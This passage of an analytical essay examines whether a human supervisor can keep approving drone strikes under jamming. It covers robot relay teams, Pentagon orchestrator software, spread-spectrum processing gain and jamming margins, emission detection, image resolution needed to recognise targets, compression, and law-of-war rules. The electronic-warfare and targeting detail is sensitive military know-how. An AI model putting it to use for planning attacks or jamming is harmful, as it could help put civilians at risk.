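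The drone must at least be able to fly safely while it waits for an answer. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (Sahu and Kumar, 2026) describes a civil system in which a ground vehicle supervises a small drone that takes off from a larger one and lands back on it in the air. Each aircraft stabilizes itself, so network problems do not directly destabilize it. When data on the larger drone's position arrives late, software predicts the position for a short time. The system completed 17 of 20 outdoor trials.

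If software predicted the supervisor's missing answer from her past decisions and the drone acted on a predicted yes, the software would have approved the target, however well it imitated her. A later message from her couldn't undo the strike the way a new message corrects a position estimate.

### Carrying the question back

Research on robot teams offers a more developed version of the second rule, in which the team sends one robot back to the operator with everyone's reports instead of having every robot look for a signal. *iHERO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with robots that explore buildings and caves and can communicate only at close range.

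Their robots form a ring, and each one meets its two neighbors at agreed times and places. When two robots meet, they merge their maps, schedule their next meeting and decide whether one of them must visit the operator before then. Because reports travel around the ring, the robot that visits the operator can deliver reports from the whole team.

The operator sets a limit, *T*, on how old any robot's data may become before she has an update. If the oldest report a returning robot delivers dates from time *s*, the next robot must reach her by *s* + *T*. For example, if the limit is 120 seconds and the oldest report dates from second 60, the next robot must arrive by second 180. The oldest report in each delivery must also be newer than the oldest in the previous one, or one robot's data could stay out of date forever.

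This guarantee restricts how far the team can go. For an operator who stays in one place, Tian and colleagues give the greatest distance as

*d* ≤ (1 − 1/2^*N*) × *T* × *v* + *N* × *r*

where *N* is the number of robots, *v* their top speed and *r* their radio range. A lone robot has to go out and come back within the limit, so it can cover only half the distance it could travel in that time. A larger team can hand reports from one robot to the next and get close to the full distance. For a drone that flies at 25 meters per second with a ten-minute limit, the formula gives 7.5 kilometers plus one radio range. Six such drones could reach about 14.8 kilometers plus six radio ranges.

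In a simulated office of 50 by 30 meters, six robots with a 120-second limit covered only 53 percent of the floor and spent most of their time traveling and meeting. With a 240-second limit they mapped the whole floor, but the operator got news only four times in almost 13 minutes. Tian and colleagues found that letting the operator move closer helped. In a test with a 160-second limit, a second move raised the explored share from 70 to 100 percent. A supervisor of armed drones could gain range in the same way, but would be nearer to the enemy.

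A strike request also needs an answer, but the guarantee covers only reports to the operator. In one simulation with three robots, the operator gave an order to a returning robot, and the third robot learned of it 73 seconds later. The limit on reports to the operator was 160 seconds, so a request and its answer could have taken nearly four minutes even if the operator had replied at once. An approval valid for two minutes might have expired before it arrived.

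*FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) adds a second stage for requests that need more than a yes or no, where a person must inspect something or take the controls of a robot. A messenger brings the request back, and other robots then form a chain between the operator and the place in question, each within range of the next. The chain can carry live video and steering commands. For a supervisor who can't tell a launcher from a truck in the small picture, the video would give a better view.

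The chain of robots takes time to set up. In simulation, with eight robots and a messenger due every 60 seconds, the team took 303.6 seconds on average from finding a task to finishing it, and 465 seconds at worst. Leaving every request until the exploration was over took 894 seconds on average. When the operator stood still, the team completed only 60 percent of the tasks, because it did not have enough robots to build the longer chains. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method with three real robots in an office. The robots had a chain in place at 294 seconds, and the operator had finished inspecting one room and pushing open the door of another at 523 seconds.

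These robots moved at about half a meter per second, and aircraft would be far faster. Aircraft also have farther to go, and a launcher can drive away, whereas every task in FlyKites had a fixed location. Nobody was attacking the robots. Tian and colleagues planned for breakdowns. If a robot misses a meeting, its neighbor waits for a set time and then treats it as failed, and the others form a smaller ring. However, any report that only the missing robot carried is lost.

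Even so, the research suggests that a cut-off drone may have options besides giving up the target or attacking without permission. One drone can watch the target while another carries the request for approval to the operator. The exchange then takes place at short range, where a distant jammer has much less effect. The method needs at least two drones to spare and a target that stays put for some minutes.

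### What developers have disclosed

The Pentagon's largest recent effort to put many vehicles under one operator is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a software competition with up to $100 million in prizes. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the American armed forces, opened it in January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) asked for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into actions by a fleet. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, then director of the Warfare Group, wanted commanders to use plain language to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities."

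Giving orders in plain language is convenient but makes it harder to tell whether they include approval to attack. "Stop any launcher that leaves the valley before dawn" could be an order to search and report back, or advance approval to attack a class of targets. People who work together usually know which one the speaker means, but software has to turn the sentence into a definite permission, and the commander needs to see that permission before the link fails.

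Donovan also said that the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker," must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. When the link is broken, nobody can know what the drones are doing at that moment. DIU's announcement included no rule for what the vehicles should do in that case.

Evaluators have since tested the entries live, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. They assessed whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could work with a range of unmanned systems. An entry could do well on both under any of the five link-loss rules. The department plans to publish the results when the competition ends, and figures on lost contact would be the most useful addition.

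The orchestrator is supposed to work with any vehicle, including ones not designed to cooperate. A supervisor might use one screen to control drones from three companies, each with a different built-in rule for losing the link. When jamming starts, one group might circle, another might turn for home, and the third might attack under authority loaded before takeoff. Even after learning the common interface, the supervisor would not necessarily know which group would do what.

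In a California demonstration with real vehicles, Scout AI (2026), an American defense company, showed how approval might work in its Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. A commander stated the mission's goal, and Fury drew up a plan and submitted it for approval before carrying it out. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and arranged the next actions by itself, with a human "in the loop for supervision."

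The commander approved the plan, but Scout AI does not say whether he also had to approve the vehicle as a target once the drone had found it. If he didn't, the arrangement is closer to what this field usually calls "on the loop", whatever the company calls it. Scout AI says the software can work in degraded communications, which might mean that short approvals still get through or that the fleet continues without them. The company does not specify what the fleet does if the link is lost.

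A demonstration with a working link can't show what a drone will do when no answer comes. Two forces could buy identical drones and controls, and in an exercise with good radio contact their records would match, with a request, an approval and a strike each time. If the link failed, one force's drones could hold while the other's attacked whatever fitted their instructions. The only difference might be a setting entered before takeoff, and an outsider would have to read the setting or cut the link to find it.

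CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities."

Neither that phrase nor the 2023 directive's wording about human judgment specifies what a drone must do when it loses contact. The 2012 clause on lost communications was more specific, but it covered only weapons that the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous. A force that wanted its drones to keep attacking new targets under jamming could seek permission to field the same aircraft, with the same screen, as an autonomous weapon.

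## Why can a short approval get through jamming that stops video?

A radio message gets through jamming when the receiver gets enough energy per bit relative to the jammer's noise. At a fixed power, a transmitter puts more energy into each bit when it sends fewer bits per second. A second of sharp video contains about 6,000 times as much data as a hundred-byte approval, so the supervisor's radio can send the approval very slowly and still finish in seconds. If the radio also spreads the slow message over a wide band of frequencies, the enemy has to spread the jamming over the same band.

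### Energy per bit

The jam-to-signal ratio is the power of the jamming divided by the power of the wanted signal, both measured where they enter the receiver. Engineers usually state it in decibels (dB), a scale on which each additional 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten. A ratio of 20 dB means the jamming is 100 times as strong as the signal, and 3 dB means it is about twice as strong.

*Objective 3.10*, a US Air Force Academy course reading, compares jamming to a home crowd shouting while the visiting quarterback calls a play. If the crowd is louder than his loudest yell, it will drown him out. He could still repeat each word many times until his teammates pieced it together, if the play clock allowed.

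A slow radio message works much the same way. The receiver adds up everything that arrives during a bit to determine whether it is a one or a zero. The signal pushes the total steadily in one direction, while noise pushes it both ways at random and partly cancels itself out, so a longer bit gives a more reliable total.

A message sent slowly can still be jammed, because it normally occupies a narrow slice of the spectrum. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *EP for Communications* points out that such a signal shows up as a tall spike at one frequency, where an enemy can aim a jammer's whole output. Encryption doesn't help, since it hides the message's content but not the spike.

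### Processing gain

Spread spectrum radios resist jamming by using a secret code, shared by sender and receiver, to spread the signal over a band much wider than the data needs. In the direct-sequence version, the sender multiplies each bit by a fast pattern of pluses and minuses. The receiver multiplies what arrives by the same pattern, which undoes the first multiplication and returns the message to a narrow band. The jamming goes through only the second multiplication, which spreads it across the wide band. A narrow filter then keeps the message and removes most of the jamming.

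Scholtz (1977), in *The Spread Spectrum Concept*, worked out how much jamming is left. With an ideal code, the fraction that passes the filter is the bandwidth of the data divided by the bandwidth of the spread signal. The result hardly depends on how the jamming is distributed within the band, so the enemy gains nothing by concentrating on one frequency. The processing gain is the same ratio turned over. For a simple signal the data bandwidth in hertz roughly equals the data rate in bits per second, which gives

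processing gain = *W* / *R*

where *W* is the width of the band and *R* the data rate. The energy argument leads to the same place. If *S* is the power of the signal and *J* the power of the jamming, each bit brings an energy of *S*/*R*, while the jammer puts *J*/*W* into each hertz of the band. Dividing one by the other gives

(*S*/*R*) ÷ (*J*/*W*) = (*W*/*R*) ÷ (*J*/*S*)

In decibels, division becomes subtraction, so the receiver is left with the processing gain minus the jam-to-signal ratio. In the Academy's example, a code with 1,000 pluses and minuses per bit has a gain of 30 dB, which leaves 10 dB against a jammer 20 dB stronger than the signal. In a demonstration described in the same reading, a jammer 12 dB stronger than the signal stops an ordinary narrow link. A code with 64 pluses and minuses per bit, a gain of about 18 dB, brings the errors back to near zero.

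In frequency hopping, the other common method, the transmitter and receiver jump together from channel to channel in an order set by the shared code. Bluetooth hops 1,600 times a second over 79 channels. A jammer without the code has to spread its power thinly over every channel or concentrate it on a few and miss the rest. Error-correcting codes can repair a moderate number of bits lost to the jamming.

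Only part of the processing gain can counter jamming. Adamy's textbook *EW 102* defines this part, the jamming margin, as the processing gain minus equipment losses and the signal-to-noise ratio the receiver needs to read the data.

### Three messages in one band

Suppose a link has a 10 MHz band and the receiver needs 10 dB to read a message with few errors. This example leaves out equipment losses, and a real receiver might need more or less than 10 dB.

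| Message | Data rate | Processing gain | Strongest jamming the receiver can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live video | 5 Mbit/s | 3 dB | One fifth as strong as the signal |
| Target chips on a link like CODE's | 50 kbit/s | 23 dB | 20 times as strong as the signal |
| Very slow approval | 100 bit/s | 50 dB | 10,000 times as strong as the signal |

The video fails even when the jamming is weaker than the signal, but the slow approval, sent with the same transmitter in the same band, gets through when the jamming is 10,000 times stronger. However, at 100 bits per second, even a hundred-byte approval takes eight seconds to send, and a 12-kilobyte target chip would take 16 minutes.

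In free space, a radio signal loses three quarters of its power each time the distance doubles, so a jammer's signal is 100 times as strong, or 20 dB stronger, when the jammer is ten times closer. The 50-kilobit link has 20 dB more gain than the video, so the same jammer would have to come ten times closer to stop it. A jammer that could just stop the video from 50 kilometers would have to come within 5 kilometers to stop the target chips and within about 220 meters to stop the slow approval.

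A jammer that works at a tenth of the range covers a hundredth of the area, so an enemy needs about 100 times as many jammers, or 100 times as much power, to jam the same territory.

Free space is a fair approximation when a jammer has a clear view of a drone in the air. Near the ground, hills and soil make signals weaken faster with distance. The textbook chapter *Exposing UAS Vulnerabilities via Electronic Warfare (EW)* reproduces a US Army rule that raises the ratio of distances to the second power over level ground and to the fifth over very rough terrain. At the fourth power, 20 dB corresponds to a jammer about three times closer, compared with ten times in free space. Rough ground weakens the wanted signal as well as the jamming, so it favors whichever transmitter is closer to the receiver. It also narrows the gap between the range at which a jammer can stop video and the range at which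 it can stop a short message.

### The picture and the reply

The two halves of an approval exchange differ in size and are exposed to jamming in different places. Drones generally send much more data than they receive, as civil figures show. ITU (2011), a report by the UN's telecommunications agency, uses maximum rates of 10 kilobits per second from a pilot's station to an unmanned aircraft and 320 kilobits per second back. ITU's earlier *Characteristics of unmanned aircraft systems and spectrum requirements* (2009) estimates that such aircraft would need 4.6 MHz of radio spectrum for ground links to them and 29.4 MHz for links from them. The difference comes mostly from video and weather radar. According to the same report, an aircraft flying fully autonomously should need very low data rates in both directions.

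A request with a 12-kilobyte picture contains 120 times as much data as a 100-byte reply. If equally powerful transmitters take the same time to send each message, the reply can tolerate about 21 dB more jamming.

The reply needs that advantage because its receiver is on the drone, close to the enemy. *EW 102* stresses that a jammer works only on receivers.

An example with invented numbers shows how size and position combine. The supervisor is 80 kilometers from the valley, as before, and a jammer is 8 kilometers from the drone. The jammer is 100 times as powerful as the supervisor's radio or the drone's, and all the antennas work equally well in every direction. Each message can use the 10 MHz band from the table.

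The supervisor transmits with a hundredth of the jammer's power and is ten times as far from the drone as the jammer is. The jamming that reaches the drone is therefore 10,000 times (40 dB) stronger than her signal, and she can send only 100 bits per second. The jammer is about as far from her as the drone is, so the jamming she receives is only 100 times stronger than the drone's request, and the drone can send 10 kilobits per second. At these rates, the picture takes about ten seconds to arrive and the approval about eight. Live video from the drone would fall short by a factor of 500, or 27 dB.

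So in this case deferral takes about 18 seconds of transmission, plus the time the supervisor needs to decide. If the jammer stood midway between the drone and the supervisor, the picture would be harder to send than the approval. If the jammer came within 800 meters of the drone, her rate would drop to one bit per second, and the approval would take more than 13 minutes to send. In the earlier example it was valid for only two minutes, so the drone would have to reject it even though the message could still get through.

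The supervisor can do more to overcome jamming than the drone can. A station on a truck can have a stronger transmitter and a larger antenna pointed at the drone, and every tenfold increase in the power reaching the drone lets her send data ten times faster. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) notes that battery capacity limits how far a small drone can raise its own power. As jamming gets stronger, the drone's requests for approval may therefore stop getting through before the supervisor's replies do.

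### Shorter hops

Shortening the link also helps it resist jamming. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, complains that people who plan jamming focus on the jammer's strength at the receiver and neglect the distance between the two radios. Either radio can move toward the other until the wanted signal is at least as strong as the jamming, which specialists call burning through. A link with processing gain starts to work well before that point.

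According to the free-space formula in *Objective 3.10*, the signal-to-jamming ratio rises with the square of the jammer's distance from the receiver and falls with the square of the sender's distance. A relay drone halfway between the supervisor and the valley would leave a last leg of 40 kilometers, half the direct distance, so her message would be four times as strong when it reached the drone. In the example with the jammer at 8 kilometers, sending the message over that leg would take two seconds instead of eight over the direct link.

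Scharre asked Tousley, who directed the DARPA office that ran CODE, how a person could stay involved under jamming. Tousley had short links in mind. He contrasted jamming his link over 1,000 miles with jamming the link between two missiles flying in formation, perhaps 300 meters apart. In free space, a signal from the same transmitter would be about 29 million times as strong (75 dB) over the shorter distance. That difference is larger than the gain from spreading the slowest message in the table.

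The comparison is physically sound and helps explain why a team of drones can keep sharing data after it loses contact with its commander. It is less useful for explaining human approval, because neither missile has a person aboard and the approval still has to travel the long distance from the supervisor. Short hops help only if there are enough of them to reach her, or if she moves closer, perhaps in the crewed aircraft that DARPA's graphics showed behind the drones.

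A signal crossing 1,000 miles usually goes by satellite because the curve of the earth blocks a direct path. Satellite signals are weak after traveling so far, which makes them easier to jam or imitate, according to a note from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford. But an enemy who wants to block commands on their way up to the satellite has to be inside the area that its receiving antenna covers, near the command station, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Jamming* (2023). The drone's own antenna, which receives the weak signal coming down, is easier to reach.

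Geography can also protect the upward path. A paper from MITRE, which runs research centers for the US government, studies a ground station placed where the satellite is just above the station's horizon but below the horizon of a jammer on the ground, so the jammer has no line of sight to the satellite. Such a site may be hard to find, so the paper examines an airborne relay, which can be positioned more freely.

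Each relay also gives the enemy another receiver to jam and another aircraft to shoot down. If the chain has no spare path, losing one link cuts the whole connection. The relays in the middle are safer from a jammer in the valley than the drone is, but the last hop must still reach the drone.

### Removing the jamming at the receiver

Spreading and slow transmission help a receiver recover the message despite the jamming that enters it. A receiver can also subtract the jamming. The survey *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) calls this elimination and includes methods that use several antennas, which pick up the jamming and the message in different proportions.

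In *Jamming-Resistant UAV Communications*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) built a two-antenna receiver that could decode a signal 40 dB weaker than the jamming. The receiver uses the preamble, a known sequence at the start of existing kinds of radio message, to find the message's timing and frequency and cancel the jamming. It doesn't need to measure beforehand how the signal or the jamming travels.

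That figure matches the tolerance of the 100-bit approval in the table, without slowing the message down. If such receivers work as well in combat, which one hardware experiment can't establish, a supervisor might get far more than a still picture past a single jammer, and the case for building a weapon around tiny messages would weaken. In general, two antennas can cancel jamming from one direction, so an enemy could respond by placing a second jammer somewhere else.

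Light offers another way out. The Hoover note describes optical links as narrow beams that are hard to intercept, much harder to jam than radio and able to carry more data. Some drones already have them, mostly for links with the ground, but links from one drone to another are at an early stage. Cloud and smoke can block the beam. (Fiber-optic drones avoid that problem by trailing a cable.)

For the nearer term, Hoover suggests letting one expensive drone direct a swarm of cheap ones that carry only simple optical receivers. The expensive drone could pass on an approval optically, but a cheap drone without an optical transmitter could not send its picture back that way. Someone would have to decide from the expensive drone's view, or the cheap drone would have to request approval by radio.

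### Asking gives away a position

A drone has to transmit to request approval, and Hoover warns that electronic sensors are good at finding both drones and their control consoles by their radio emissions. Spreading the signal also helps hide it. A spread signal can be weaker than the background noise that any receiver picks up, as GPS signals are, so a listener without the code may not notice it. Scharre mentions that the newest American fighters have hard-to-detect links of this sort inside enemy airspace, though with limited range and bandwidth.

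In Scholtz's example, a system with 30 dB of processing gain needs a signal 10 dB above the noise after the receiver has applied the code, so the signal can be 20 dB below the noise before that step. An eavesdropper with a similar receiver but no code would have to make up those 20 dB, for instance by using a better antenna or moving closer. Even then, he can't read the message if the system also times its data to match the code, but knowing that a drone is overhead may be enough for him.

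An enemy listener can easily get close to a drone over enemy territory. If the supervisor is 80 kilometers from the drone, a listener 8 kilometers from it already gains the full 20 dB. The supervisor is harder to find because the enemy's nearest receivers are probably much farther from her, but she has more to lose if the enemy finds her.

Resisting jamming and hiding compete for the same processing gain. In Scholtz's example, all 30 dB of gain is used to keep the signal 20 dB below the noise in transmission and raise it 10 dB above the noise in the receiver, which leaves none for resisting a jammer. Once jamming starts, the drone has to send more slowly, which keeps it on the air longer, or transmit with more power, which makes it easier to find. Hoover also suggests low power, directional antennas and short bursts for staying hidden, but a jammed drone has trouble keeping its power low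 and its bursts short.

A drone with authority to attack on its own could avoid this risk, because it could search, identify a launcher and strike without transmitting anything. A drone that waits for approval has to send a picture, its largest message, when it is closest to the enemy. It could reduce the risk by sending the picture at very low power to a nearby messenger drone.

### When the rate falls to zero

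In the formula, more jamming only makes the link slower. Real links can stop altogether, partly because real receivers don't always meet the formula's assumptions. Scholtz's derivation assumes that the receiver adds the signal and jamming together without distortion, and that its copy of the code is already aligned. A powerful jammer nearby can overload the receiver's first amplifier, and the code can then no longer separate the signal from the jamming. When that happens, waiting longer won't recover the message.

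The alignment is vulnerable as well. *Exposing UAS Vulnerabilities via Electronic Warfare (EW)* explains that both ends must use the same code in sync, and that synchronizing may delay a transmission. On an intermittent link, the radios may have to synchronize again each time contact returns. A ten-second gap in the jamming would be too short for an eight-second approval if the radios first needed three seconds to synchronize.

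Terrain can block the link even without jamming. A drone that drops behind a ridge to look under the trees may lose its path to the supervisor completely, and a code can't recover a signal that doesn't arrive. The same ridge might also block the jammer's signal, which would help if a relay were overhead.

Some jammers record the signal and send it back slightly late, with the correct code still on it, instead of transmitting noise. Scholtz shows that a suitable code can reject most of this, because the delayed copy no longer lines up with the receiver's pattern. But the 2026 survey of small drones says that jammers can get around spread spectrum by sensing and reacting to hopping patterns or the timing of messages. Timing is a weakness in an approval system because an enemy who detects the drone's request knows that an answer is probably due within the next minute or so, and can save his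 power for that minute. A supervisor's radio can repeat the answer at irregular moments until the approval expires, which forces the enemy to keep jamming and perhaps reveal where he is.

Tousley told Scharre that jamming "won't be necessarily everywhere, all the time." Defense One's *The US Military’s Drone Swarm Strategy Just Passed a Key Test*, a 2018 article on CODE's trials in Arizona, describes years of Pentagon research into finding small openings in the spectrum for short bursts of essential data, and reports that the trials demonstrated the technique. But DARPA's own announcements give no figures for bursts sent or received.

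Independent figures would be useful for any of these radios. The survey found no standardized benchmark for how well small drones resist jamming, so buyers have to rely on numbers that manufacturers and researchers obtained under conditions they chose themselves. A claim that a link survives jamming 40 dB stronger than its signal is of little use to a supervisor unless she knows the data rate, the number of jammers, and whether any of them could detect the drone's request for approval.

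## Is one small picture enough to decide on?

One small picture is usually not enough to decide whether to attack a truck. The picture often shows enough to tell the truck from a tank, but people nearby may be too small to see, and the scene can change while the picture is being sent.

### What the link can carry

A kilobyte is 8 kilobits. At CODE's 50 kilobits per second, a 10-kilobyte picture takes 1.6 seconds to send and a 20-kilobyte picture takes 3.2. If twenty drones each send one 15-kilobyte picture over the same link, the last picture arrives after 48 seconds. These times leave out error correction and everything else the link has to carry.

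Scharre argues that a person doesn't need much bandwidth to authorize targets. He writes that snapshots of a military object and its surroundings, at 10 to 20 kilobytes each, may look fuzzy, but an untrained person can still make out trucks or military vehicles in them. Atherton says only that the same pictures might help supervisors keep track of what the drones are doing. In 2018, Defense One found it "hard to imagine" that a drone with so little bandwidth could send back enough information for an informed choice.

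### How many pixels a person needs

Military engineers have long relied on criteria that John Johnson of a US Army laboratory presented in 1958. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes his method. Johnson moved a target away until trained observers could barely detect it through an image intensifier. At that distance, he showed them a bar pattern with the same contrast as the target and made the bars finer until the observers could barely make out the separate bars. He then counted how many pairs of bars, one dark and one light, fitted across the target's smallest dimension. He repeated the procedure for harder tasks.

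Detection means seeing that an object is there. Recognition means telling its class, such as a truck or a person. Identification means naming it as specifically as the observer's knowledge allows, for example as a pickup truck or an enemy tank. Johnson's averages for nine military targets were 1.0 line pair for detection, 4.0 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. In 1974 he and Walter Lawson described such values as the resolution at which observers succeed half the time, and lowered the recognition value to 3.

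A digital picture needs at least two pixels for each line pair. At one bit per pixel, which is moderate compression for a photograph, 15 kilobytes hold 120,000 pixels, or 400 by 300. The table applies Johnson's 1958 figures for a truck and a standing soldier to such a picture, taking the truck's smallest dimension as 3 meters and the soldier's as half a meter.

| What the supervisor wants to know | Line pairs needed | Pixels across the object | Largest area the picture can cover |
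|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a truck? | 4.5 | 9 | 133 × 100 m |
| What kind of truck? | 8.0 | 16 | 75 × 56 m |
| Is something there the size of a person? | 1.5 | 3 | 67 × 50 m |
| Is it a person? | 3.8 | 8 | 26 × 20 m |
| What kind of person? | 8.0 | 16 | 13 × 9 m |

On these figures, Scharre is right about vehicles. A 15-kilobyte picture can show what kind of truck the drone has found, with some ground around it. But a person in that picture is less than three pixels wide, just under the size that Johnson's observers noticed half the time. If the drone zooms in enough for the supervisor to tell a soldier from a farmer, the picture covers little more than the truck.

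Success half the time is also a low standard for a strike. Donohue cites experiments by David Schmieder and colleagues on detection against different backgrounds. In moderate clutter, where the background has a fair amount of roughly target-sized detail, observers needed 1.0 line pair to succeed half the time and 1.7 to succeed nine times in ten. In heavy clutter they needed 2.5 for the lower rate and an estimated 7 for the higher. If identification requires the same 1.7-fold increase as detection in moderate clutter, the area a picture can cover while still showing the kind of truck shrinks from 75 by 56 meters to about 44 by 33. In a wooded valley, the area may well be smaller still.

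The pixel counts are probably optimistic for other reasons too. Donohue objects that Johnson's criteria come from laboratory tests with models, and that nobody had verified them in the field against real targets. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, replaced the criteria with a metric that also accounts for blur, noise and contrast. They show that blur and noise hide faint details while bold ones stay visible, so a launcher under a camouflage net could vanish from a picture in which a white van is still obvious. They add that untrained observers find thermal images very difficult to interpret, so Scharre's untrained person might do well by day and badly at night.

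*How many pixels make an image?* (Torralba, 2009) provides evidence for Scharre's view. People shown color pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels could tell what sort of scene each one was and name four or five of the objects in it with 80 percent accuracy, even though some of those objects were unrecognizable by themselves. They evidently used the rest of the scene to work out what a blob was. This helps when the scene is typical, but the same habit could lead the supervisor, who expects a launcher in the valley, to mistake a logging truck for one.

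The drone makes her task easier because its software has already found the vehicle and can center it in the picture, but she still has to find anything else that matters. According to Donohue, the researcher Herschel Self found that people seldom search a picture systematically until a quick look at the likely places has failed. They went back over those places repeatedly, sometimes forgot which parts they had searched, and tended to find objects near the center sooner. A child at the edge of a picture centered on a launcher would therefore be easy to miss.

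### What compression takes away

Compression removes detail beyond what the camera has already lost. In *Effects of image compression on sensor performance*, O'Shea and Jacobs (2008) tested people on pictures compressed in two common ways and found that the damage behaved like extra blur on every pixel. Packing more pixels into the same 15 kilobytes therefore adds less detail than you would expect from the pixel count.

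How much compression people can tolerate depends on the method and the task. *Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance in the Mini-RPV System*, an older Army experiment, compressed coarse video from a small remotely piloted aircraft, starting from 3.02 megabits per second. Recognition of vehicles had already suffered at a compression of 7.5 to 1, about 400 kilobits per second, and detection had clearly suffered at 15 to 1. Better compression methods do much less harm. In *Evaluation of the tactical utility of compressed imagery*, Irvine, Eckstein and colleagues (2002) had military analysts work with radar images compressed 50 and 100 times. Ordinary JPEG compression hurt, but two more advanced methods left the images nearly as useful as the originals. The analysts still did slightly worse at counting and identifying vehicles, the tasks closest to a supervisor's.

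Newer compression software fails in a more dangerous way. Generative compression sends a little information about a picture, and an AI model at the receiving end fills in plausible detail. *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026), a survey, warns that the result can look perfectly realistic but differ substantially from the original, and that at extremely low data rates the software adds large structures that were not in the original.

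In *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) compressed a 256-by-256-pixel picture to as few as 16 bits. As they used fewer bits, the results resembled the original less and less, but an AI model still rated their contents as recognizable and natural. Sixteen bits can distinguish only 65,536 pictures, so the software has to supply almost all the detail.

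That would help on a link jammed down to 100 bits per second, which could carry 16 bits in a sixth of a second. But the supervisor might see a sharp, convincing picture of a launcher when the drone had photographed a logging truck. If the picture were blurred, she could at least tell that she was missing something. Pictures meant for approval should come from software that loses detail visibly, even if they look worse.

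### From recognizing a vehicle to approving an attack

The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the same basic principles.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objects. Fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are protected.
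- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, take feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to break the rules.

Recognizing a launcher satisfies only part of the first rule. The picture might not show whether the crew have climbed out with their hands up, or whether a family is sheltering behind a wall 40 meters away. It also gives little information about the military advantage of a strike. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire brings more advantage than destroying an empty one on its way to a repair shop, and the two may look identical.

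A still picture shows very little of a person's behavior, which matters as well as appearance. Scharre, a former soldier, recalls lying on an Afghan mountainside with his sniper team in 2004 when a girl of five or six came up from a village with two goats. She walked a long, slow loop around them and kept glancing over. They heard what they thought was whistling, but later realized it was her radio, which she was using to report their position to Taliban fighters. Scharre says that the laws of war set no minimum age, so her spotting made her a lawful target, but that shooting her would have been wrong. Nobody on the team suggested it. A snapshot would have shown a child and two goats, which happens to lead to the right decision. If an adult had done the same thing, a supervisor with one picture could not have told whether the person was a spotter or a shepherd.

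The supervisor can get some of the facts from sources other than the picture. She may have intelligence on the launcher's unit, a list of protected sites and the positions of friendly troops, none of which has to cross the link from the drone. One small picture may be all she still needs when another aircraft has watched an empty stretch of desert all morning. But if the drone finds a pop-up target on the edge of a village that nobody has been watching, she has to get nearly everything from the picture, and a small one can't show her that much.

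This largely explains the disagreement between Scharre and Defense One. The experiments support his claim that people can recognize military vehicles in small pictures, at least by day and against a plain background. But he is wrong to treat recognition as most of what it takes to authorize an attack. Defense One is right about the village but too pessimistic about the desert, where the commander can be well informed before the drone sends anything.

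A force that has only one small picture because of jamming can still hold fire. Under the treaty, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. A force that hits the wrong people might argue that one poor picture was all the verification feasible under jamming, but that is a weak excuse.

### When the picture is a minute old

Suppose the launcher is driving along a straight road at 10 meters per second (36 kilometers per hour), and the supervisor approves the strike based on a picture that is one minute old. The launcher is now 600 meters from where she saw it. If the drone has tracked it without a break, the drone will still attack the right vehicle, but she judged the surroundings of a place the vehicle has left. If the picture covered 75 by 56 meters with the launcher in the middle, the launcher left that area in less than four seconds.

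A parked launcher is less of a problem, but people move too. Someone walking at 1.5 meters per second covers 90 meters in a minute, enough to cross the whole picture.

When twenty drones share the link, waiting for it adds to the delay. If they all take their pictures at the same moment and don't replace waiting pictures with newer ones, the last picture is 48 seconds old when it arrives, and a vehicle at the same speed has moved 480 meters.

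An approval can limit the place of an attack as well as the time. The supervisor might permit the attack only on a certain stretch of road, or only if the launcher hasn't moved. This takes only a few extra bytes, and the drone can check the condition without contacting her. The limit prevents the drone from attacking the launcher after it has moved into the village, but doesn't protect villagers who walk up to the launcher.

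### What a better look costs

The supervisor has several ways to learn more. The times below are for CODE's 50 kilobits per second and don't include flying or thinking.

| Remedy | Data | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Damage estimate from the target's position | About 100 bytes | 0.02 s |
| Another look at the same size | 15 kB | 2.4 s |
| Wider picture, 400 × 300 m | 15 kB | 2.4 s |
| Two more angles | 30 kB | 4.8 s |
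| Wider picture, sharp enough to notice a person | 540 kB | 86 s |
| Ten seconds of video at 1 Mbit/s | 1,250 kB | 200 s |

The damage estimate needs the least data because the drone has to send only a position and its margin of error. The supervisor's computer can draw the danger area on a stored map, as it might have done for the hospital in DARPA's 2016 video. The map won't show people who happen to be on the road.

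Viewing the target from another angle can help more than extra pixels. Johnson tested a single observer with a model battleship and found that recognition took about 3 line pairs from most angles but 5.5 from nearly head-on. If the same holds for a long launcher, the supervisor would need less than a third as many pixels from the side as from the front. Flying the drone round to the side takes time and may bring it closer to the air defenses. A second look from the same place helps less with identification but shows whether anything has moved.

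The wider picture takes little data only if it is coarse. At one meter per pixel, it shows roads and houses, but a person is half a pixel wide. Making people noticeable across the same area takes 36 times as much data. At the jammed drone's 10 kilobits per second from the earlier example, the sharper picture would take more than seven minutes to send and the video clip almost 17, so both would be badly out of date on arrival.

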